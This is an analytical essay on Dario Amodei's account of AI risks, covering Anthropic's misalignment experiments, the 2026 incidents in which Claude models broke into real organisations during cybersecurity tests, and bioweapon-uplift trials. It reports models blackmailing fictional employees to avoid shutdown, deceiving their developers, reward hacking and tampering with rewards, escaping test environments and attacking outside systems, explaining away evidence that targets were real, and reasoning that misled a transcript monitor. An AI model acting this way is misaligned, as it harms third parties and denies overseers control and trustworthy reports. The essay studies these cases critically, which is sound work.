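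All four matter. An unintelligent system could do little damage, and one without agency could only give advice. An incoherent system would rarely turn its bad impulses into a plan, and if developers could control a system well, they would correct it in time.

Amodei says that misalignment is neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles, but that it has a "measurable probability". This is hard to deny, partly because he gives no numbers, and the size of the risk depends on them. If training leaves a model with 10,000 odd tendencies, one in a hundred of them persists, and one in a hundred of those is destructive, the model will have one destructive tendency on average. If it starts with only a hundred odd tendencies, the chance of a destructive one is about 1%. His argument is enough to show that companies should spend money on the problem, but it can't settle a dispute with someone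 who thinks an AI takeover is likely.

He also considers whether many AI systems could keep each other in check, as people do. He doubts it, because companies use similar training methods that could all fail in the same way, and most systems may be built on a few base models. Even a few misaligned copies might do great harm with technologies that favour the attacker. thezvi adds that the balance among humans depends on limits that AI systems don't share. A person can be in only one place at a time, must rely on others who may not cooperate, and eventually dies.

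### Experiments and entrapment

Amodei supports the moderate claim with three of Anthropic's experiments. In one, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived Anthropic's employees and undermined their instructions, apparently because it believed it should resist evil people. In another, they told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Leading models from other companies often did the same.

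Anthropic later attributed its models' failures on this family of tests to a gap in their training. Nearly all of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tool use, which didn't prepare the models for situations in which they could act. Repeating that kind of training on a smaller model reduced the bad behaviour only slightly. This explanation counts against the view that such behaviour is inevitable, because a company can fill a gap in training, but it also shows how easily a developer can leave one.

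The remaining experiment concerned reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing the task properly. Researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where it could. After cheating, Claude began to behave destructively in other ways too. Amodei thinks Claude had concluded it was a "bad person" and acted accordingly. Anthropic fixed this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because that would help the researchers understand their environments. With this instruction, cheating no longer implied bad character. On its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic describes a related result, in which a model trained on examples of cheating did not learn to cheat when the training prompts asked for it.

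Critics have complained that experiments like these entrap the model, because researchers build a situation in which bad behaviour is the logical next step and are then surprised when it occurs. Amodei replies that ordinary training may also contain traps, which developers will recognise only in retrospect. For instance, people tell a model to obey humans and not to do certain bad things, and the model then reads about many humans who do those things. He adds that the cheating experiment used environments from Anthropic's real training.

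This answer is good for the cheating experiment but weaker for the blackmail test. The researchers invented the blackmail scenario, so the test shows that a model is capable of blackmail but gives little evidence of how often such a situation would arise.

Anthropic has since run a larger experiment on cheating. It trained a fairly large model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as bad. These flaws would be much less concentrated in real training, although Anthropic had found problems of various kinds in over 10% of its environments in the spring. The experiment therefore shows one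 way ordinary flaws could cause serious misalignment, but not how likely that is.

The result also offers some support for the old argument that Amodei rejects, which predicts that a system with a harmless goal will remove the people or controls that stand in its way. The model's goal was high scores, and it tried to get around safety monitoring because the monitoring kept it from getting them.

Testing before release might catch such a model, but Amodei doesn't think companies can rely on it. A model that behaves better when it notices a test can pass and still be dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested in some of Anthropic's evaluations. In another experiment, researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe it wasn't being evaluated, and it became more misaligned.

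### Labels, arguments and a ceiling on ability

thezvi thinks Amodei is at his weakest when he criticises people who are more worried than he is. Amodei warns against "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. thezvi regards the word as a slur, and agrees with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that such labels are unacceptable and that the essay doesn't engage with the actual arguments. He also finds "autonomy risks" too polite a name for the possibility that AI takes over and everyone dies, because it gives readers who would rather not listen an easy way out.

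Amodei acknowledges that many people have thought soberly about AI risk for years, and he writes openly about the extermination of humanity. But he attributes the pessimistic argument to "many who adopt the doomerism" without naming any of them, so readers can't check whether he has described anyone's position correctly.

Amodei's critics say the argument that advanced AI would be fatal doesn't depend on the AI having a single goal. thezvi quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known proponent of the argument. Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips, but he says the single goal just makes the example easier to explain. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would behave the same way because it would need resources for all of them. thezvi adds that the AI doesn't have to judge actions only by their results, since a system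 that cared about virtue could also conclude that it would be good to become more powerful.

Yudkowsky's reply addresses the narrow goal but not the rest of Amodei's objection, since a model with many humanlike habits and scruples may not pursue even a hundred goals very efficiently. thezvi answers that this complexity reflects the limitations of current models, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would overcome it and act optimally. They disagree about whether more capable models will keep the characters that training gives them. If they do, Amodei's approach could work, but if those characters fade as ability grows, evidence about them will be of little use when it matters most. Amodei says that models are becoming more coherent, though they could do so without staying kind.

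This strengthens thezvi's complaint, which Greenblatt shares, that the essay considers AI only up to the level of geniuses. Amodei partly anticipates the problem. He thinks hidden traps are especially likely to appear when AI systems go from less to more powerful than humans, because they can then do many more things, including hiding what they do. But he doesn't ask whether his methods would still work on systems far beyond that point. He is fairly optimistic that character training will carry over to new situations, but concedes that nobody can be sure.

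Harlan Stewart, another critic whom thezvi quotes, accuses the AI industry of reversing the burden of proof. He argues that companies should have to show that their projects won't destroy the world, but they instead demand proof of disaster before they will change course. Amodei does ask for stronger evidence before governments impose heavy rules. He says a credible risk is enough for Anthropic itself to make significant sacrifices, but he asks for more from governments because laws also bind people who don't believe in the danger. Stewart's point still has force, because the danger would also harm people who do believe in it.

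### Break-ins during tests

Much of this debate concerns future systems, but in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents involving existing models. OpenAI had just reported that its own models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar incidents and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Fortune (2026) reported both disclosures.

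The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes exercises in which models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the internet open. Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits. They also ran without the filters that normally block hacking, because Anthropic wanted to measure their full ability.

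The three models reacted differently to the real systems they found. The table includes the rating Anthropic gave each case in September, from red for the most worrying to green for the least.

| Model | How it interpreted the real systems | What it did | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Briefly suspected they were real, then explained the evidence away | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security firm's database | Two red, one orange |
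| Internal research model | Tested whether they were real and reached the wrong conclusion, then corrected it | Broke into one company, then stopped by itself | One orange, one yellow, one green |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise | Continued the attack in all four runs and took data | Two yellow, one green |

On 30 July Anthropic blamed the incidents more on the test software and how people had run it than on any misalignment in the models. The models had, arguably reasonably, believed their prompt. On 31 August the company called the incidents a failure of both operational security and alignment. Anthropic's full assessment, published in September, described the models' behaviour as misaligned in two ways. The models interpreted evidence with a bias towards carrying on, and they recklessly kept working on the task even when this could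 cause harm. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate all four.

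### Between a goal and a mistake

Anthropic's July account made the incidents sound like the "innocent mistakes" it had mentioned in 2023. Anthropic never defined the phrase, but one ordinary test is whether the person would have acted differently if they had known the facts. Anthropic's researchers could run a similar test on the models by replaying an incident from the middle with altered evidence.

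Mythos 5 did badly. Just as it was about to commit to its plan, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It abandoned its original route every time only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

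Mythos 5 was also able to interpret the evidence correctly. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the information from the incident one piece at a time, the copies classified 79% of it as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified the system as real in about 1% of its steps. Being in the middle of a task seems to have made the difference. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

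None of this proves that the model knew the truth and hid it. The researchers found no sign that it was aware of being dishonest, and examining its internal workings gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. But good evidence should correct an innocent mistake, and the model mostly kept making the same claim despite such evidence.

The other two cases are closer to mistakes. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but wrongly believed it had permission, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal model stopped as soon as it realised the truth, but that may have been luck, since it carried on in most replays.

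No model showed any goal beyond the exercise, worked with other copies or tried to avoid oversight, so these were not the scheming systems that the pessimistic argument describes. Anthropic's word for the behaviour was recklessness, which many legal systems place between intention and accident. It applies, for example, to a driver who doesn't want to hit anyone but speeds through a crowded street. The innocent mistake in July was largely a human one, because Anthropic and its partner didn't know that internet access was open.

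Human error can't explain every incident. In a separate test that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. Anthropic has not yet published its assessment of that case.

Of Amodei's five kinds of risk, the incidents fit only autonomy risks. Nobody was misusing the models, since the testers wanted them to attack a fictional company and they attacked real ones instead. Amodei's imaginary security adviser first asks what the country of geniuses wants and whether it is hostile. In these incidents, the answers would be that the models were trying to finish an exercise and weren't hostile. Those answers would have reassured the adviser, but the break-ins would still have happened. Assessing autonomy risks therefore also requires asking how much harm a system will risk to complete an ordinary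 task.

Amodei's essay describes an extreme version of the same failure, in which an AI exterminates humanity because it believes it is playing a video game. Training could encourage such a belief, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning that nothing was real. In one episode, it paid with a colleague's credit card. These environments were in fact simulated, but a model that learns to behave badly in simulations could also behave badly in the real world if it mistakes it for a simulation. Amodei had predicted that this sort of trap would look obvious in retrospect. However, Anthropic hasn't shown that this problem caused the July incidents, and the behaviour became rarer as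 training went on.

### How newer models compare

Anthropic has since measured biased reasoning in 11 of its models, using 12 simulated scenarios and a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the two newer models.

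The improvement is large, but the scores may not reliably predict behaviour. Opus 4.7 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, yet Anthropic found Opus 4.7's behaviour in the real incident less worrying. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on the real internet. Its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5.

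Monitoring, another defence that Amodei recommends, had a similar weakness. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors that can block an action as it happens caught this behaviour reliably.

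Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for the biased reasoning, but it did find a decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, only one of which had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks because it suspected that they made the model lazy, its employees found that version much more usable, and the alignment tests showed only a small difference. It now thinks that removing the tasks was a mistake and says it won't make this kind of compromise with more powerful models. Anthropic describes this as a choice between alignment and usefulness and doesn't mention its competitors, but AI companies compete for customers partly by making their models more useful.

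## People using AI to cause mass destruction

Nobody involved in the break-ins of July 2026 wanted to do harm, but the next kind of risk in Amodei's essay, misuse for destruction, starts with a person who does. Core Views barely mentioned misuse, but four and a half months after it was published, Amodei told the United States Senate that misuse was the danger he most wanted lawmakers to consider.

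### The Senate testimony

Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) sorted the risks of AI by when they would arrive. Short-term risks were already present or imminent, and included bias, loss of privacy, factual errors and propaganda. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, particularly with biology. Long-term risks would come from increasingly autonomous systems, which might be hard to control and could, at the extreme, threaten humanity.

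This scheme includes both sources of risk from Core Views, but it groups risks by when they might arise. Amodei placed the alignment problem in the long term. He split up disruption, placing the balance of power between nations in the medium term but assigning employment to no period, because he thought disruption to jobs would take a different form in each. The innocent mistakes also reappear, as "catastrophic mistakes" that autonomous systems might make. Misuse became more prominent because Amodei expected it to be the first danger that could kill on a large scale.

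In his spoken statement, published in *Transcript* (Hendrix 2023), Amodei said that the medium-term risks presented "an alarming combination of imminence and severity". He also chose them because long-term risks were so abstract and distant that he thought governments might do best to approach them by practising on more imminent ones. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who testified beside him, divided severe risks into those that malicious people cause on purpose and those that come from misaligned systems. This is close to the old division into misuse and accidents, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had found too narrow.

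Amodei asked Congress to consider requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, with top priority given to testing for misuse in biology, computer systems and radiological materials. He accepted that such tests might slow AI development substantially, and that the slowdown might be necessary. In January 2026 he took a milder position, and he did not call for mandatory testing again until June.

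### Six months with biosecurity experts

The warning about biology relied on a study that Anthropic had carried out with outside experts over the previous six months. The study must have begun around January 2023, so Anthropic was already investigating biological misuse when it published Core Views.

The researchers wanted to know whether AI could supply the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, the steps that require specialised expertise and cannot be found in textbooks. Amodei told the senators that existing systems could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that, if progress continued, systems would fill in all of them within two to three years unless companies added safeguards. According to The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), he said AI could not yet help to build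 a biological weapon.

A day after the hearing, Anthropic published a fuller account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning a model without its usual monitoring and learning to get around its refusals. The model gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers only occasionally in most areas but often in some, and larger models did better. Anthropic thought a model could speed up an attacker's work and make some tasks possible that the internet alone would not. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It had also found that filtering the model's output and changing its training reduced the danger, and had added both measures to its public model.

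Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive, which is reasonable, but it meant outsiders could not check the evidence for the main claim, including how hard the questions were and how often the model answered them correctly. Amodei offered senators a private briefing and said that officials who had already been briefed found the results disquieting. Anthropic published no comparison between people using a model and people using a search engine, and listed that experiment as one it still wanted to run. More than 150 hours over six months is also only about six hours a week, which is modest for a finding that the company's chief executive took to the Senate.

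### Ability and motive

By 2026 the argument was more general. Amodei begins with an essay that the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote 25 years earlier. Joy feared that new technologies would put extreme destruction within reach of individuals because, unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare materials or large facilities. From this, Amodei concludes that mass killing requires both ability and motive, and that few people have had both.

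Amodei suspects that people with the ability to cause mass destruction are less likely to want to. Someone capable of releasing a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined character, a promising career and a great deal to lose, and such a person rarely wants to kill strangers at great personal risk. A disturbed loner may want to, but can't acquire the skill. Amodei's exceptions are Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who mailed bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years; Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks; and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious disease, which Amodei says was beyond even their abilities.

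AI would break this link by giving the loner the virologist's ability. Amodei worries less about a model reciting facts than about it guiding an average person through a long process for weeks or months, helping whenever something goes wrong, as technical support does with a faulty computer. He adds that AI might let existing experts do even more damage.

The argument would still work if ability and motive were unrelated, because spreading the ability would give it to more people who want to kill. But it does require AI to supply most of what the loner lacks, which includes equipment, money, hands-on skill and patience as well as knowledge. Most of the objections concern whether AI can do this.

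Amodei also mentions a worse possibility, which would need AI far more capable than any that existed when he wrote. In 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Existing organisms might be unable to break them down, so they could spread without limit and in the worst case destroy all life on Earth. The scientists thought mirror bacteria might be possible in one to a few decades. Amodei fears that powerful AI could shorten that time and help someone use the organisms. He admits that the science is very uncertain, but takes the risk seriously because the possible harm is so large.

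### The objections

When Anthropic first raised biological risk in 2023, sceptics replied that all the necessary information was on Google. Amodei says this was never true, because some key steps and much practical know-how are not online. He adds that by the end of 2023 models were clearly providing more than Google could for some steps. This is plausible, although much of the early evidence was in the study that Anthropic kept private. Even if all the information were online, a web page couldn't look at a failed experiment and suggest a correction, which is the kind of guidance he worries about most.

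Sceptics then argued that models could help with theory but not with the whole process. Amodei answers with Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which he says show models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He thought models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no particular training in biology, complete the whole process.

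Another objection is that society could stop an attacker at a different point, for example by having companies that make genetic material check every order for dangerous sequences. Amodei supports making this screening compulsory, but as an addition to safeguards on AI, not a replacement for them. He points out that no federal law required it, and that when MIT researchers ordered material containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 of 38 suppliers filled the order.

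The sceptics have a stronger case here than Amodei's short answer suggests. Screening works whichever AI model an attacker has used, whereas Anthropic's safeguards protect only Anthropic's models. Amodei told the Senate that attackers could steal a model, build their own or adapt an open one, and he concedes in the essay that some companies don't filter dangerous answers. The law didn't require screening, which is a good reason to change the law but doesn't show that safeguards on AI would stop more attacks.

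Amodei thinks the best objection, which he says he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that few people would try. A disease may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work also takes months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. He replies that this is flimsy protection, because one person who acts on a wish to kill as many people as possible is enough, however rare that wish is. Motives can also change, ideological terrorists such as the 11 September hijackers do prepare patiently, and advances in biology might one day allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry.

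Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he thinks the chances, added up across millions of people and several years, amount to a serious risk of a major attack. Nobody can say how large that risk is without an estimate of how many people would try. Still, the possible death toll, which he puts in the millions or more, would justify expensive precautions even if the probability were quite low.

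### What "doubling or tripling" means

Amodei does not say which measurement gave him this figure, but one published trial comes close. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Anthropic reported these results in the system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model:

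| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

These scores measure the quality of a written plan, not the likelihood of carrying it out. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, whether or not they used Claude. Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from such results, and Amodei's figure may come from that model, but the company also said it was unsure how well the results apply in practice.

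Anthropic had decided in advance that an improvement of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's improvement was 2.53 times, which Anthropic concluded was too close to the lower limit to be reassuring. The trial could show that a model was safe enough but not that it was dangerous, because even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high as the internet-only average.

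Other tests gave similar results. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and noted substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. The trend also worried Anthropic. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had scored 1.53 times the internet-only average, and Anthropic had reported that even the best plan written with that model's help contained mistakes that would make it fail in the real world.

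### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it had not used before. The tier is meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls make it harder for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal the model, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor conversations in real time and block dangerous answers. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

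Anthropic presented this as a precaution, writing that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required the protections and might remove them if the model did not need them. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) called the possibility of AI helping individuals to build such weapons "uncertain and not yet empirically established", and said that it could not be quantified with solid real-world statistics.

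Eight months later, Amodei wrote that the measurements had led Anthropic to decide the model "needed" these protections. This is correct under the policy, because the higher tier applies whenever Anthropic can't show that a model is far enough below the danger threshold. But Anthropic had not found the model to be over the threshold, and readers of the essay could easily think it had.

Acting before the evidence is complete makes sense here because good evidence arrives slowly. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that rigorous long-term trials don't fit AI companies' release schedules, and advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need. Amodei put the cost of one such safeguard, the classifiers, at close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and feared that competitors would remove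 theirs to save money.

### Novices in a laboratory

Planning an attack and carrying one out require different skills. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a pilot study that Anthropic ran in a laboratory in 2024. Eight participants followed basic procedures, and those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, which led Anthropic to suspect that hands-on skill was less of a barrier than many experts believed. Anthropic helped sponsor a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the charity Sentinel Bio.

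That study appears to be the one reported in February in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), since it had both of these funders and the researchers thanked Anthropic staff for helping to design and run it. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

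The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. Forecasters in a companion survey had expected higher rates, 27% with AI and 12% without. Parry, Williams and colleagues report that survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* They consulted 30 people with a strong forecasting record, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

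So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The smaller steps provide more evidence, and participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a doubling but not a tripling.

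The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was modest. The models were useful for step-by-step instructions but often gave wrong answers on a task that required exact genetic sequences, and novices were poorly equipped to notice the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went by.

The result was very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Together, these trials suggest that by 2025 AI had done much to overcome novices'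 lack of knowledge, but rather less to overcome their lack of practical skill.

This supports Amodei's concern about the direction of change more than his figure. It also bears on his 2023 forecast of two to three years, since the two-year mark fell in July 2025, during the laboratory trial. Models were not then filling in all the missing pieces for novices, even in simplified tasks with materials and equipment provided. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case, because both models and users are improving. Companies have since released much stronger models. The trial also did not measure how much models help skilled people. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4 unlikely to give them substantial help with new kinds of weapon.

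### Why biology ranks above cyberattack

Amodei says biology is by far his greatest worry in this category, because an attack could kill many people and is hard to defend against. A disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organise quickly, so much of the damage happens before any response. He thinks cyberattacks are less deadly and easier to defend against.

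In 2023 Amodei justified his focus on biology by how imminent and how severe the risk was. Cyberattacks have since proved the more imminent risk, though not the more severe one. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that general-purpose models, once equipped with a new set of tools, could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers. In his 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened on a large scale, while he knew of no biological attack that used AI. The break-ins disclosed in July 2026 showed what a malicious user could do with an equally capable model without safeguards.

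Biology still ranks first by the number of people who might die, which is a sensible measure for a category about mass destruction. Cyberattacks are more likely than biological ones, as Amodei acknowledged in June when he put cybersecurity first on his list for mandatory testing. His hope for defence is harder to assess, but it isn't encouraging that Anthropic found its own models' break-ins by searching old records, in one case months later.

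### Spies among the terrorists

Amodei's example of large-scale misuse is state-sponsored espionage, which his argument about ability and motive doesn't explain. A government that spies on its rivals already has a motive and can hire people with the ability. AI gives it more labour at a lower price, so the danger is that it can spy faster and more often. Safeguards designed to keep expert knowledge from amateurs would do little to prevent that.

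In its 2025 tests, Anthropic was more flexible about actors than Amodei was in his essay, because it started from the weapon and then considered who might want it. ASL-3 concerned individuals and groups with basic training, while ASL-4, the next tier up, concerned state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

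## Governments and companies using AI to seize power

States are also the main actors in Amodei's third kind of risk, misuse for seizing power.

### From side effect to deliberate act

Core Views described shifts in power as a side effect of rapid AI progress, without naming anyone responsible. Amodei's January 2026 essay described the danger as a dictator, a government or a company using AI to seize power. He had already made most of this change in two earlier pieces.

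In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei saw no strong reason to think AI would favour peace and democracy in the way he expected it to favour health. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and he thought it would probably improve propaganda and surveillance, an autocrat's main tools. He argued that people who wanted AI to favour democracy would have to fight for that outcome.

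Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries, and offer a share in AI's benefits to any that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing. Amodei called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

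He also hoped AI would help dissidents inside autocracies. Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia, has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on a population, and Amodei imagined everyone carrying an AI more skilled at this than Popović. He discussed fairer courts and better public services for democracies, but not the possibility that an elected government would use the same AI against its own citizens.

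In late December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and cost less to train. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei argued that this made limits on selling chips to China more important. Cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips, he wrote, because companies spend the savings on training smarter models. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but could hardly hide a hundred billion, he argued, so well-enforced controls could determine whether China had such AI at all.

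If China got the chips, both countries would have powerful AI, and Amodei feared that China would direct more of its talent and money to military uses and take a commanding lead. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would have powerful AI to themselves for a while, and they might make that lead last because AI can help build better AI. He added in a footnote that he wanted to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance, not to deny them AI's benefits in science and medicine.

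In 2025 Amodei hoped democracies would gain a lead that might become permanent. A year later he still wanted them to lead, but he ranked them second among the actors who might use AI to seize power.

Naming actors gives policymakers something to act on. A government can refuse to sell chips to another government, and a legislature can forbid its police to use certain software, whereas nobody can impose sanctions on rapid progress. But focusing on actors can miss shifts in power that happen without anyone trying to seize it. Suppose a city records street conversations to solve murders. A later council uses the transcripts to plan for protests, and the next one asks who organised them. Each council has a respectable reason, but by the end people no longer speak freely in public. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call this a structural risk. Amodei writes that the tools he discusses "structurally tend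 to favor autocracies", even when they have legitimate uses, but he focuses mostly on who might abuse them.

### The four tools

Existing autocracies depend on people to carry out their orders, and these people often refuse to be as cruel as their rulers would like. Amodei thinks AI would remove this limit. He lists four ways it could help someone take or keep power.

| Tool | What powerful AI might do with it | Amodei's rule for democracies |
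|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Direct millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army, or follow every citizen | Use with great caution and strong oversight |
| Surveillance | Break into any computer system, read the world's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so outright | Never use for mass surveillance at home |
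| Propaganda | Get to know people over months or years and shape all their opinions | Never use for mass propaganda at home |
| Strategic advice | Act as a "virtual Bismarck" that plans diplomacy, war and research, and makes the best use of the other three tools | Use with care and scrutiny |

The evidence is stronger for drones and surveillance than for propaganda. Drones are already central to the war in Ukraine, though Amodei notes that most of them are not fully autonomous. China has used AI surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs. To argue that AI propaganda could work, Amodei relies on AI psychosis and people's attachments to chatbots. These show that a model can strongly affect some of its users, but not that a government could persuade most of a population to adopt an ideology of its choice.

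Amodei's claim about surveillance also seems to conflict with his hope that defenders can keep up with cyberattacks. He answers in a footnote that attack and defence may be fairly balanced when both sides have similar AI, but that a country whose AI is much stronger than everyone else's could still break in.

### The four actors

Amodei worries most about actors with good access to AI, a lot of political power or a history of repression. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first because it has all three. China is second only to the United States in AI, its government is autocratic, and it already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there. He says he has no animus towards China and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

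Democracies that are competitive in AI are second on Amodei's list. He wants their armies and intelligence services to have AI, since he sees no other way to resist autocracies. But he compares democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can attack the body it protects. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of the army at home. Such safeguards work partly because repression takes many people, some of whom will object. AI tools need very few operators, so a government might use them to get around the safeguards. Amodei says some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

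The third group is undemocratic countries that don't develop leading models but host large datacentres, often built by foreign companies. Such a government could seize a datacentre and run the AI inside it. Amodei considers this a smaller danger, because the government would have a copy of someone else's AI but couldn't build the next one.

Amodei puts AI companies last and admits that, as the head of one, he finds this awkward to say. These companies train the models and know best how to use them, and some have tens or hundreds of millions of users. A company could use its products to brainwash its customers. But it lacks a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what it would need to build to create an autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

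Companies rank low on this list because they lack legitimacy and infrastructure, though their access to AI alone would put them near the top. A company that works closely with a government can borrow both legitimacy and infrastructure, while the government gains the expertise it was missing. Amodei seems aware of this, since he wants people to watch AI companies' connections with government as well as the companies themselves.

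### Deterrence, countermeasures and a runaway lead

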